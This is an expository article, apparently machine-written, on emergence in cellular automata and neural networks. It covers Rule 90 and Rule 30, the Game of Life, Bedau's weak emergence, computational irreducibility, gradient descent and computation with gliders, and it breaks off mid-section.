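# Emergence in cellular automata and neural networks: how patterns, coordination and learning arise from repeated simple rules

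## Cellular automata and neural networks as repeated rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change step by step according to the same local rule. A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths, called weights, determine what the network computes. Both consist of many copies of a simple part, and both can do things that no single part can do. In a cellular automaton, shapes can travel across the grid even though the cells stay in place. In a neural network, each unit only multiplies, adds and compares, but enough units together can recognise faces and write computer programs.

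Scientists and philosophers often call such results emergent, a word with several senses. In one modest sense, weak emergence, a property of the whole follows from the facts about the parts, but can only be derived by simulation. Arguments about emergence concern how two descriptions of the same system relate. The micro level describes single cells, units or weights, and the macro level describes larger patterns and behaviours. Cellular automata are useful test cases because anyone can state their micro level completely, often in one line.

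### Cellular automata

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines a cellular automaton by four choices:

- a grid of identical cells, in one, two or more dimensions;
- a finite set of states, of which each cell has exactly one at each step;
- a neighbourhood, the small set of nearby cells (often including the cell itself) on which a cell's next state depends;
- an update rule, the table or function that gives the next state for every possible arrangement of states in the neighbourhood.

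Normally all cells update at once, using the states from the previous step. The states of all cells at one moment make up a configuration, so the automaton amounts to a function that turns each configuration into the next.

For a single row of cells, write sᵢ(t) for the state of cell i at step t. If the neighbourhood reaches r cells to either side, the update rule φ has the form

sᵢ(t+1) = φ(sᵢ₋ᵣ(t), …, sᵢ(t), …, sᵢ₊ᵣ(t)).

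With k possible states there are k^(2r+1) different neighbourhoods, and the table needs one entry for each. Under the formula, a change in one cell can spread at most r places per step.

The smallest interesting case has two states (0 for white, 1 for black) and r = 1. There are then eight neighbourhoods, and since each can lead to 0 or 1, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. These are the elementary cellular automata. The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave them their standard numbers, from 0 to 255. As Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, explains, the eight entries of the table, read as a number in base 2, are the rule's number. For Rule 90 the table is:

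| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of centre | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01011010, is binary for 90 (64 + 16 + 8 + 2). A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, whatever its own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a row of students, each of whom wears a hat to class if exactly one neighbour wore a hat to the previous class.

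From one black cell, the first four steps of Rule 90 are these:

```
step 0   · · · · ■ · · · ·
step 1   · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
step 2   · · ■ · · · ■ · ·
step 3   · ■ · ■ · ■ · ■ ·
step 4   ■ · · · · · · · ■
```

At step 1, the cells on either side of the black cell each have one black neighbour and turn black, while the centre has none and turns white. At step 2, the centre has two black neighbours, so it stays white, and only the cells two places out turn black. These two are far enough apart that each turns both its neighbours black, giving four black cells at step 3. The cells between those four each have two black neighbours and stay white, so only the outermost cells are black at step 4. Each of these grows its own copy of the pattern until the copies meet at step 8 and cancel. Further steps keep building triangles inside larger triangles indefinitely.

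The triangles have a short explanation, even though they appear nowhere in the rule table. If each cell added its neighbours' numbers instead of comparing them, the rows would form Pascal's triangle: 1, then 1 1, then 1 2 1, then 1 3 3 1, then 1 4 6 4 1. Rule 90 keeps only whether each number is odd. A formula can therefore give the state of any cell in the millionth row without computing the rows in between. Some elementary rules have no known shortcut of this kind.

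The best-known two-dimensional automaton is the Game of Life, by the Cambridge mathematician John Conway. Its cells are squares, either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. All other cells die or stay dead.

Three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise dead grid become a vertical row of three in one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle touch all three live cells, so they become live. Every other dead cell touches at most two and stays dead. By the same reasoning, the next step restores the horizontal row. Conway called this pattern a blinker. The blinker works only if all cells update simultaneously.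 If a player removed the two end cells before looking for births, the middle cell would be alone and the pattern would vanish. In *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, the magazine column that made the game public, Gardner (1970) therefore recommended counters of two colours, so that players could tell newborn cells from old ones until the move was complete.

Gardner reports that Conway chose this rule after a long period of experiment with three aims. No starting pattern should allow a simple proof that it grows without limit, some patterns should nevertheless appear to do so, and simple patterns should change for a long time before they die out, settle or start to repeat. Life is therefore not a typical rule. Because Conway selected the cell-level rule for the large-scale behaviour it produces, Life does not prove that simple rules in general produce rich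 patterns.

### Neurons, networks and training

An artificial neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further number, the bias. It then applies a fixed function f, the activation function, to the total:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

If f is a threshold, the output is 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The term "weights" usually includes a network's biases.

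One threshold neuron is often not enough to implement a cellular automaton rule, as Rule 90 shows. Suppose a neuron receives the states of the left and right neighbours, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, and outputs the cell's new state. It must fire when only one neighbour is black, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It must not fire when neither is black, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron also fires when both neighbours are black, but Rule 90 requires the new state to be white in that case.

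A layered network, in which the outputs of one row of neurons are the inputs of the next, can compute Rule 90. If l and r are the states of a cell's two neighbours, one neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(l + r), another computes h₂ = ReLU(l + r − 1), and an output neuron computes h₁ − 2h₂. The output is 1 when l + r is 1, and 0 when l + r is 0 or 2, which matches Rule 90.

Some networks, called recurrent networks, contain loops, so a neuron's output at one step can affect its own input later. A recurrent network therefore has a state that carries over from step to step, unlike a layered network without loops, which responds only to its present input. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described "nets with circles" and noted that activity could go round a circle indefinitely, so the present state might depend on events at any distance in the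 past.

The weights for Rule 90 came from thinking about the problem. Nobody can find the weights for recognising a photograph in this way, and so programmers obtain them by training. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, works out for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

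new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A ReLU neuron with a single input x = 2, weight w = 0.5 and bias b = 0 outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1. If the desired output is 3, the squared-error loss is L = (1 − 3)² = 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and with respect to b it is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Both are negative, so raising w or b slightly lowers the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and b becomes 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The output is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, and the loss falls to 1. Another step gives an output of 2.5 and a loss of 0.25.

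The calculation is the same in principle for a network with many layers. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. This method needs functions with a usable slope. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its derivative cannot be used to determine which way to move the weights. This is one reason trained networks use functions such as ReLU.

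### Repeating a rule and changing a rule

A cellular automaton repeatedly applies a fixed rule to a changing configuration, while training a neural network repeatedly applies a procedure that changes the network's own rule. Discussions of emergence often confuse these two kinds of repetition. Rule 90, for example, still updates its cells from the same table after a million steps. Each step of gradient descent, however, slightly changes the network, so it would respond differently to the same input. Once training is over, the weights normally stay fixed, and a recurrent network then behaves like an automaton, applying the same rule to a new state at each step.

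Cellular automata and neural networks call for different explanations. The update rule and the starting configuration are enough to explain a blinker. We can point to a trained network's final weights to explain why it can tell cats from dogs, but we also want to know why it has those weights, which depends on the examples, the loss and the history of adjustments.

The distinction between a change of rule and a change of state depends partly on how the system is described. McCulloch and Pitts assumed in their theory that the structure of a net does not change with time. Learning was a difficulty because it seemed to require permanent changes in the connections. They addressed it with a theorem that "alterable synapses can be replaced by circles." Suppose a connection starts to work only after two neurons have once been active together. A loop of unchanging neurons can produce the same effect.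 The joint activity starts an impulse that keeps circulating in the loop and holds the connection open permanently. Learning then changes the state of a larger network whose rule stays fixed. Gradient descent can be described the same way, as one fixed rule applied repeatedly, if the weights count as part of the state.

McCulloch and Pitts warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation. They took real learning to be a lasting physical change that survives sleep and coma. Distinguishing temporary states from lasting changes also remains useful in practice, because in most artificial networks the state changes quickly in response to the current input, while the weights change slowly in response to errors over many examples.

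### An automaton as a neural network

The Rule 90 network above computes the next state of one cell. Running the whole automaton requires a copy of the network at every cell, with the outputs fed back in as the next inputs. Convolutional layers in image-processing networks also apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of a grid. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2018) showed that every cellular automaton is equivalent to a convolutional network run in a loop.

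A ReLU network can compute the rule of any two-state cellular automaton. It needs one neuron for each entry of 1 in the rule table, to detect the neighbourhood that leads to a black cell. The neuron gives weight +1 to cells that should be black and −1 to cells that should be white, and its bias is 1 minus the number of black cells in the pattern. A perfect match gives a total of 1, while any mismatch gives 0 or less, which the ReLU turns into 0. An output neuron then adds up the detectors' outputs to give the cell's next state.

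Some rules need far fewer neurons than that. Gilpin gives explicit weights for the Game of Life, and another small set is easy to check by hand. Let the kernel give weight 1 to the cell itself and weight 2 to each of its eight neighbours. If c is the cell's state and n the number of live neighbours, the total is z = 2n + c. A live cell with two live neighbours has z = 5, a dead cell with three has z = 6, and a live cell with three has z = 7. Every other case gives 4 or less, or 8 or more. The Life rule therefore says that a cell is live at the next step exactly when z is 5, 6 or 7, and four ReLU neurons are enough to express this:

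next state = ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(z − 7) + ReLU(z − 8).

For z = 6 this gives 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for z = 8 it gives 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0.

Training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's total is negative for every training example, its output is always zero. Slight changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so the derivatives are zero and gradient descent does not change those weights.

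A neural cellular automaton is a cellular automaton whose update rule is a small neural network, usually a trained one. Its cells generally hold lists of continuous numbers instead of one of a few states, so that gradient descent can train the rule. In *A New Kind of Network?*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) point out that a learned rule is attractive because even a two-state automaton with Life's nine-cell neighbourhood has 2⁵¹² possible rules, far too many to search one by one. Training such an automaton involves both kinds of repetition. The computer runs the current rule for a number of steps, compares the result with a target, and adjusts the weights by tracing the error back through those steps. It then repeats the process with the altered rule.

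### A short history

The neural network is the older of the two ideas. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published their model of threshold neurons in 1943. According to KubeDojo's *The Neural Abstraction*, the mathematician John von Neumann cited no other work in his 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer.

A few years later von Neumann was looking for a mathematical model of a machine that could copy itself. He began with robots and factories in three dimensions. Wolfram Science's *History of cellular automata*, Wolfram's own account, credits a 1951 suggestion from Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's colleague, for the move to a flat grid of cells. The automaton von Neumann constructed in 1952 and 1953 had 29 states, and he outlined a configuration of 200,000 cells that would reproduce itself. He never published it, and Arthur Burks filled in the details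 in the early 1960s, after von Neumann's death.

Conway wanted something much simpler. He began experimenting with rules in 1968, mostly by hand, and Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced the Game of Life to a wide public in October 1970. Enthusiasts collected hundreds of patterns, but according to Wolfram Science, almost nobody studied any rule other than Conway's. Wolfram began working on cellular automata in 1981 and systematically surveyed the one-dimensional rules, starting with *Statistical Mechanics of Cellular Automata* (1983). By his account, research had largely died down and he redefined the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives him a large role, but it includes Gustav Hedlund's mathematical work of 1969 and Tommaso Toffoli's reversible automata of 1977. Research on cellular automata and neural networks came together again in 2020, when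 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced neural cellular automata.

### Pattern, coherence and learning

Systems of this sort raise three problems, one of which is explaining how a rule about neighbouring cells produces patterns much larger than a neighbourhood. The eight entries in Rule 90's table do not specify the triangles it produces, and the Life rule does not specify blinkers.

Coherence is agreement or coordination between parts too far apart to interact directly. In an elementary automaton, the effect of a change spreads at most one cell per step, and no cell has access to the whole row. Even so, some automata can bring all their cells to a common state that depends on the whole row.

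The remaining problem, learning, concerns the rule as well as the configuration. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to individual weights to reduce the error on particular examples. It is not obvious from this procedure why the resulting network should also do well on examples it was not trained on.

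## Properties that can be derived only by simulation

Rule 90's triangles follow a formula, so anyone can calculate the state of a distant cell without running the automaton. For many other patterns, running the automaton is the only known way to find out what happens. The philosopher Mark Bedau bases a definition of emergence on this difference in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

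Bedau starts from two hallmarks of emergent phenomena: dependence on underlying processes and autonomy from them. Both terms are vague, and any notion of emergence that satisfies both is a candidate. But the hallmarks seem to conflict, which Bedau compares to calling something both transparent and opaque. If the cells of an automaton determine everything about a pattern, it is unclear how the pattern could be autonomous.

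### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

A macro property is nominally emergent if it is a kind of property that the parts cannot have. A cup of water is fluid, but a single molecule cannot be. This notion reconciles the hallmarks of emergence, since the whole depends on its parts and the property does not apply to them. However, it is far too broad. A single point has no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent. Yet anyone who knows that a set of points all lie the same distance from a centre can immediately conclude that they form a circle. Philosophers call properties that follow this easily "resultant", and usually contrast them with emergent ones.

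Strong emergence is the most demanding notion of emergence. A strongly emergent property depends on the parts, in that the whole cannot differ in that property unless the parts differ too. But it has causal powers that no combination of the parts' powers can explain, including effects of the whole on its own parts (downward causation). Some philosophers invoke strong emergence to explain conscious experience. Bedau sees no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science, and argues that such powers would have to be brute facts that science could not explain.

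Weak emergence lies between the two. Bedau defines it for "locally reducible" systems, in which every macro entity is just an arrangement of micro entities, and explicit rules determine how each micro entity changes based on its own state and its neighbours' states. All cellular automata are locally reducible. The micro facts are the rules and the location and state of every element. If the system is open, they also include whatever enters or leaves it, and if it is random, the outcome of each chance event. A nominally emergent property P of a locally reducible system S is weakly emergent if and only if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation".

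Simulation here means applying the local rules to every element, step after step. A shortcut derivation skips these steps. For example, the formula for a falling stone gives its position after ten seconds without working out its earlier positions. Weakly emergent properties depend entirely on the elements for their existence and causal powers. They are autonomous only in how they are explained, because no derivation is essentially shorter than retracing what the elements did.

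### Bedau's five rules

Bedau illustrates the definition with five two-dimensional automata that differ only in their update rule. In all five, each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours.

| Rule | A dead cell becomes live if | A live cell stays live if | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | always | always | every cell is live after one step |
| Spreading Life | at least one neighbour is live | always | live squares grow and merge |
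| Game of Life | exactly three neighbours are live | two or three neighbours are live | no typical behaviour |
| 3-3 Life | exactly three neighbours are live | exactly three neighbours are live | collapse to small isolated patterns |
| 2-2 Life | exactly two neighbours are live | exactly two neighbours are live | disorder spreads everywhere |

All Life and Spreading Life have no weakly emergent properties. In Spreading Life, a cell is live at step t exactly when some cell at most t rows and t columns away was live at the start. This gives the whole configuration at step one million directly from the starting configuration.

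The Game of Life is different. Bedau's example is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that roughly resembles the letter R. Its first two steps are easy to work out by hand:

```
step 0        step 1        step 2
· · · ·       · · · ·       · · ■ ·
· · ■ ■       · ■ ■ ■       · ■ ■ ·
· ■ ■ ·       · ■ · ·       ■ · · ■
· · ■ ·       · ■ ■ ·       · ■ ■ ·
```

The pattern then expands irregularly, scattering debris and sending out gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Bedau asks whether the number of live cells grows without limit. Some patterns in Life do grow forever, and the only way to find out whether this one does is to run it. After 1,103 steps, the R-pentomino settles into unchanging patterns and blinkers that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from a few gliders that have left the region. Bedau therefore considers the end of its growth weakly emergent.

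A finite run alone cannot show that a pattern has stopped growing for good. That also takes a short argument that the remaining patterns either stay as they are or repeat, and that the gliders will never collide with anything.

3-3 Life and 2-2 Life each differ only slightly from Conway's rule but behave quite differently. In 3-3 Life, the middle cell of a blinker has only two live neighbours and dies, and the whole pattern is gone after two steps. Bedau reports that random starting configurations in 3-3 Life quickly shrink to a few isolated patterns that stay still or repeat, while almost any start in 2-2 Life produces a growing, constantly changing "slime". Changing a few cells at the start does not alter this general behaviour, but in Conway's Life a single cell can determine whether a pattern dies out or keeps changing.

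Bedau nevertheless counts all three as weakly emergent. An observer can safely predict that 2-2 Life will fill up with disorder, but has to run the automaton to learn exactly what form the disorder takes. Bedau considers even the absence of unlimited growth in 3-3 Life weakly emergent, because people learned the law of collapse by watching many runs, much as they learned that rocks break windows. This is hard to reconcile with his view that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. On that view, a proof from the 3-3 rule alone that every finite pattern stops growing would show that the absence of growth had been resultant all along.

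### Computational irreducibility

A system is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its later states is essentially shorter than running it. Wolfram coined the term, and Bedau treats the property as equivalent to weak emergence.

Rule 90 is reducible. Starting from one black cell, the state of the cell x places to the right of the start after t steps is

C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

if t + x is even and x lies between −t and t, and 0 otherwise. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is entry k in row n of Pascal's triangle, counting both from 0, and a cell is black where the entry is odd.

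There is no need to calculate these enormous numbers. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. Finding a cell's color at step one million therefore requires comparing two numbers of at most twenty binary digits, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, which has seven 1s, so the row at that step has exactly 2⁷ = 128 black cells.

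No comparable method is known for Rule 30. If l, c and r are the states of the left, centre and right cells, the new state under Rule 30 is

l + c + r + cr mod 2.

In words, the cell becomes black if the left cell differs from the answer to "is the centre or the right cell black?" From one black cell, the pattern begins:

```
step 0   · · · · ■ · · · ·
step 1   · · · ■ ■ ■ · · ·
step 2   · · ■ ■ · · ■ · ·
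step 3   · ■ ■ · ■ ■ ■ ■ ·
step 4   ■ ■ · · ■ · · · ■
```

As the Rule 30 pattern grows, regular stripes form on the left, but most of the rest looks random. MathWorld gives the numbers of black cells in successive rows as 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, 7 and so on. The counts stay close to the row number, but nobody has an exact formula for them.

Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) traces all this complexity to the single product cr. Without it the rule is Rule 150, which can be solved completely with ordinary algebra. For instance, in the column next to the centre of Rule 150, the nth cell is black exactly when the binary form of n ends in an odd number of zeros.

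Irreducibility makes sense only for a whole family of questions, because a single answer always has a short description. Once somebody has run the R-pentomino, for example, anyone can write down "1,103" without repeating the work. The claim about Rule 30 is that no single method gives the nth cell for every n with much less work than running the rule.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, the successive states of the cell where the pattern starts:

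1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually repeat forever?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of work?

Running the rule directly takes on the order of n² cell updates, so a negative answer to the third question would require a much faster method. Wolfram's team has computed the first billion cells. The column does not become periodic in that range, and it contains 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Neither fact proves anything about the infinite column. Even for π, mathematicians have proved that the digits never settle into a repeating pattern but not that all digits occur equally often.

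The most progress has been on the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that, in Rule 30, the current states of a cell and its right neighbour, together with the cell's next state, determine the current state of its left neighbour. Suppose two adjacent columns both repeat every p steps from step T onwards. The column to their left must then do the same, and so must every column beyond it. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than p steps after step T and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, which contradicts the repetition. A similar argument works for columns that are not adjacent, but it cannot rule out a single periodic column.

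*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if Rule 30 starts from any finite, non-empty set of black cells, no column ever becomes permanently white or permanently black. This rules out the simplest kind of repetition. The proof works out what colors the cells to the left of a column must have for it to stay constant forever, and infinitely many of them must be black. If all the black cells start within w places of a column, it can stay constant for at most the first w + 2 states. The result depends on details of Rule 30, since under Rule 90 two black cells with one white cell between them keep that middle cell white forever. Condrey acknowledges that Jen's earlier work had already excluded permanently black columns. The next case, whether a column can end up alternating between black and white, remains open.

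The edges of the pattern are far more orderly. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, studied the mirror image of the rule. In Rule 30's own orientation, the run of black cells at the right edge has lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on in successive rows, a sequence with a nested structure that never becomes periodic. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge does repeat, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives an upper limit on its period in terms of the Fibonacci numbers. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proved that the mth diagonal has a period of at least about m/2, so the periods grow without limit.

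Each of these diagonals even has a shortcut. Nersissian's formula for the state of the eighth diagonal at step n is

C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) mod 2,

which repeats every 32 steps. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, and each one needs its own formula. Nersissian accordingly separates the cost of using a formula from the cost of finding it, and says that the theorems on diagonals do not determine how the centre column behaves. All three prize questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a project working on the first of them.

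### Proving that no shortcut exists

The most serious difficulty for Bedau's definition is that it requires that no shortcut exist, which is rarely proved. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Emergent Properties* (2025), objects to defining emergence by unpredictability because we can never know that a property is unpredictable, only that we cannot predict it with our current abilities. Bedau answers that discovering a shortcut would change which properties we think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are. This makes the definition coherent, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular property satisfies it.

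Rule 22 has a shortcut that is easy to miss. A cell becomes black if exactly one of the three cells in its neighbourhood is black. Like Rule 30, the rule is Rule 150 with one product added, here lcr. In *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) proved that it still has an exact formula when it starts from one black cell. At every even step, the black cells are at least four places apart. Each grows into a separate block of three, and one step later only the cells two places to either side of the original can be black. If two blocks would produce the same cell, it stays white. Every second row is therefore a row of Rule 90 with the spacing doubled. This shows that the product in the rule does not guarantee irreducibility, and that the shortcut depends on the starting configuration as well as the rule.

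Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers weaker claims that researchers can prove. In 2006 the computer scientists Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110, another elementary automaton, is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is in P because a computer can simply run the rule. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up with parallel computing, because every other problem in P can be translated into them with little computation. If many processors working together could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power of log t, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible. Predicting Rule 90, by contrast, can be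 sped up this way.

Matthew Cook had already shown that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but in Cook's construction the automaton took exponentially more steps than the computer it simulated. Neary and Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown, and the proof of P-completeness depends on the polynomial bound.

The theorem gives good reason to believe that Rule 110 has no general shortcut like Rule 90's, but it is weaker than Bedau's condition. It relies on the unproved assumption that parallel computers cannot greatly speed up everything in P. It applies to the hardest starting configurations, so a particular one, such as a single black cell, might still be easy. It also does not exclude moderate savings, such as a method that takes t^1.5 steps instead of t². No one has even proved that Rule 30 can carry out every possible computation. Wolfram strongly suspects that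 Rule 30 is irreducible, but notes that almost all known lower limits on the difficulty of specific computations are weak. Most reflect only the roughly log n steps a computer needs to read the digits of n.

### Chaos, degrees and surprise

Under Bedau's definition, featureless disorder also counts as emergent. The slime of 2-2 Life qualifies because its exact arrangement can be found only by simulation, and the centre column of Rule 30 is an even purer case if it has no shortcut. Rule 90's triangles do not qualify, although they form a striking pattern that appears nowhere in the rule table. Many people would give the opposite verdicts. Bedau accepts that chaos counts, and describes weak emergence as a kind of macro-level randomness relative to the micro level. He treats the richer behaviour of Conway's Life, including its ability to compute, as a separate matter that depends on a delicate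 balance of order and disorder. On this reading, weak emergence measures how hard a property is to derive, so judging whether a system is organised requires another concept.

Shalizi's own definition is closer to how people ordinarily judge what is emergent. A set of macro variables emerges from a set of micro variables if the micro variables determine the macro variables and the macro variables can be predicted more efficiently. The temperature and pressure of a gas meet this definition, but disorder with no simpler description does not. Whether even irreducible automata have such macro descriptions is a question about coarse-graining, which replaces many micro states with fewer macro ones.

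Another objection is that weak emergence comes in degrees, so the line between emergent and resultant properties is arbitrary. Bedau agrees that there is a spectrum. His core notion covers properties that nobody could derive, even in principle, except by a simulation of practicable length. A weaker notion adds properties that have a shortcut in principle but need simulation in practice, and a stronger one covers properties whose simulation would be impracticable or infinite. Wolfram likewise calls the threshold of n steps in his third prize question "somewhat arbitrary", and he expects that known regularities could bring the work somewhat below n². Such a small saving would hardly show that Rule 30 is predictable, but a method that needed only about log n steps would. The cases at either end are clear. For those in between, stating how much work the best method needs is more informative than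 asking whether the property is emergent.

Finally, Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on the observer's surprise, which varies from person to person. Wolfram expected Rule 30 to produce something simple, but a more perceptive person might not have. Bedau imagines a calculator that never makes mistakes and works vastly faster than any human. It could work out the fate of the R-pentomino in what looks to us like an instant, but if the property is weakly emergent, the calculator must still go through the steps one at a time. Similarly, people who have watched the R-pentomino a hundred times are no longer surprised by it, but they still have no shorter way to derive its fate.

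The evidence does depend on the observer. Wolfram has applied many statistical tests to the centre column of Rule 30 and found no significant deviation from randomness. He has also tried and failed to train a neural network to compute it. For years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers, and no user reported a genuine failure of randomness. These results make an easily detected regularity unlikely, but such tests can miss a shortcut. The digits of π, for example, look just as random, although a short program can compute them.

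## Moving patterns that carry signals and compute

Rule 30 turns a single black cell into something close to noise. Other automata produce small patterns that keep their shape as they travel and can carry signals from one place to another. People have built computers inside automata by combining many of these patterns.

### The glider

The best-known travelling pattern in the Game of Life is the glider, which has five live cells:

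```
step 0      step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4
· ■ · ·     · · · ·     · · · ·     · · · ·     · · · ·
· · ■ ·     ■ · ■ ·     · · ■ ·     · ■ · ·     · · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ·     · ■ ■ ·     ■ · ■ ·     · · ■ ■     · · · ■
· · · ·     · ■ · ·     · ■ ■ ·     · ■ ■ ·     · ■ ■ ■
```

At step 1, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and become live, one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right.

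The glider's pattern moves across the grid, but its cells stay in place. Only one of the five original live cells is live at step 4, and it was dead at step 3. By step 8, none of the five is live. Describing the pattern as moving is useful because anyone who has checked four steps can predict where the glider will be after four million, provided nothing gets in its way. By Bedau's definition, its movement across an empty grid is therefore not weakly emergent.

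### Logic gates and computers

If gliders arrive at regular times, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. The glider gun, a pattern that Bill Gosper discovered at the end of 1970, stays in place and emits a glider every 30 steps. According to LifeWiki's *Did you know*, it was the first pattern found to grow forever.

In *Implementation of logical functions in the Game of Life*, Rennard builds logic gates from glider guns and two kinds of collision. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other and leave nothing behind. When a glider hits an eater, a small stationary pattern, the glider disappears and the eater recovers its shape.

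A NOT gate needs one glider gun, aimed at the output. The input stream A crosses the gun's stream at right angles. When A contains a glider, it and the gun's glider destroy each other and nothing reaches the output. When A has a gap, the gun's glider reaches it. The output is therefore 1 exactly when A is 0.

For an AND gate, inputs A and B travel side by side, and the gun's stream crosses A's path first and then B's. An eater waits at the far end. The output is whatever remains on B's path:

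| A | B | The gun's glider | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | crosses both paths and hits the eater | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | collides with A's glider | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | collides with B's glider | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | collides with A's glider, so B's gets through | 1 |

NOT and AND are enough to build any logical function. For instance, "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". In *intro to circuits game of life*, Carlini points out that a circuit also needs ways to turn a stream, copy it and let two streams cross safely. Carlini then connects a NOT gate to itself to make a clock, whose output alternates between on and off.

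A universal computer needs unlimited memory, which a finite circuit of gates cannot provide. It must be able to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, has a head that follows a finite table of instructions as it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Conway obtained unlimited memory by storing a number as the distance between the circuit and a stationary block, which groups of gliders can push away or pull back. In 1982, Conway and two co-authors published the proof that Life is universal, and Paul Rendell later built a complete Turing machine in Life.

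### Rule 110

*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110 as changing a 0 to a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 to a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells keep their state.

From a random start, much of the row soon settles into a background that repeats every 14 cells. One step of the rule changes a period of this background as follows:

```
step 0   0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1
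step 1   0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1
```

The second row is the first shifted four places to the left. After seven steps the shift is 28 places, which is two periods, so every cell returns to its original state. The gliders of Rule 110 are defects in this background. Some stay in place, while others travel left or right at fixed speeds.

Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. In the 1990s he asked his assistant Matthew Cook to work out the details, and Cook published the proof in 2004. Circuits like those in Life are hard to build in one dimension because signals in a single row cannot go around one another. Cook instead used a simpler kind of computer, the cyclic tag system, which reads symbols at one end of a string and adds them at the other.

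A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of further strings, which it goes through in order, again and again. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current item of the list to the end. If it was 0, it adds nothing. In an example from *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023), the list is 101, 110, 10 and the starting string is 11:

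| String | Current item | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 101 | delete 1, add 101 |
| 1101 | 110 | delete 1, add 110 |
| 101110 | 10 | delete 1, add 10 |
| 0111010 | 101 | delete 0, add nothing |
| 111010 | 110 | delete 1, add 110 |

With a suitable list, such a system can imitate any Turing machine. It remained to show that Rule 110 can imitate the tag system. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe how the collisions do this:

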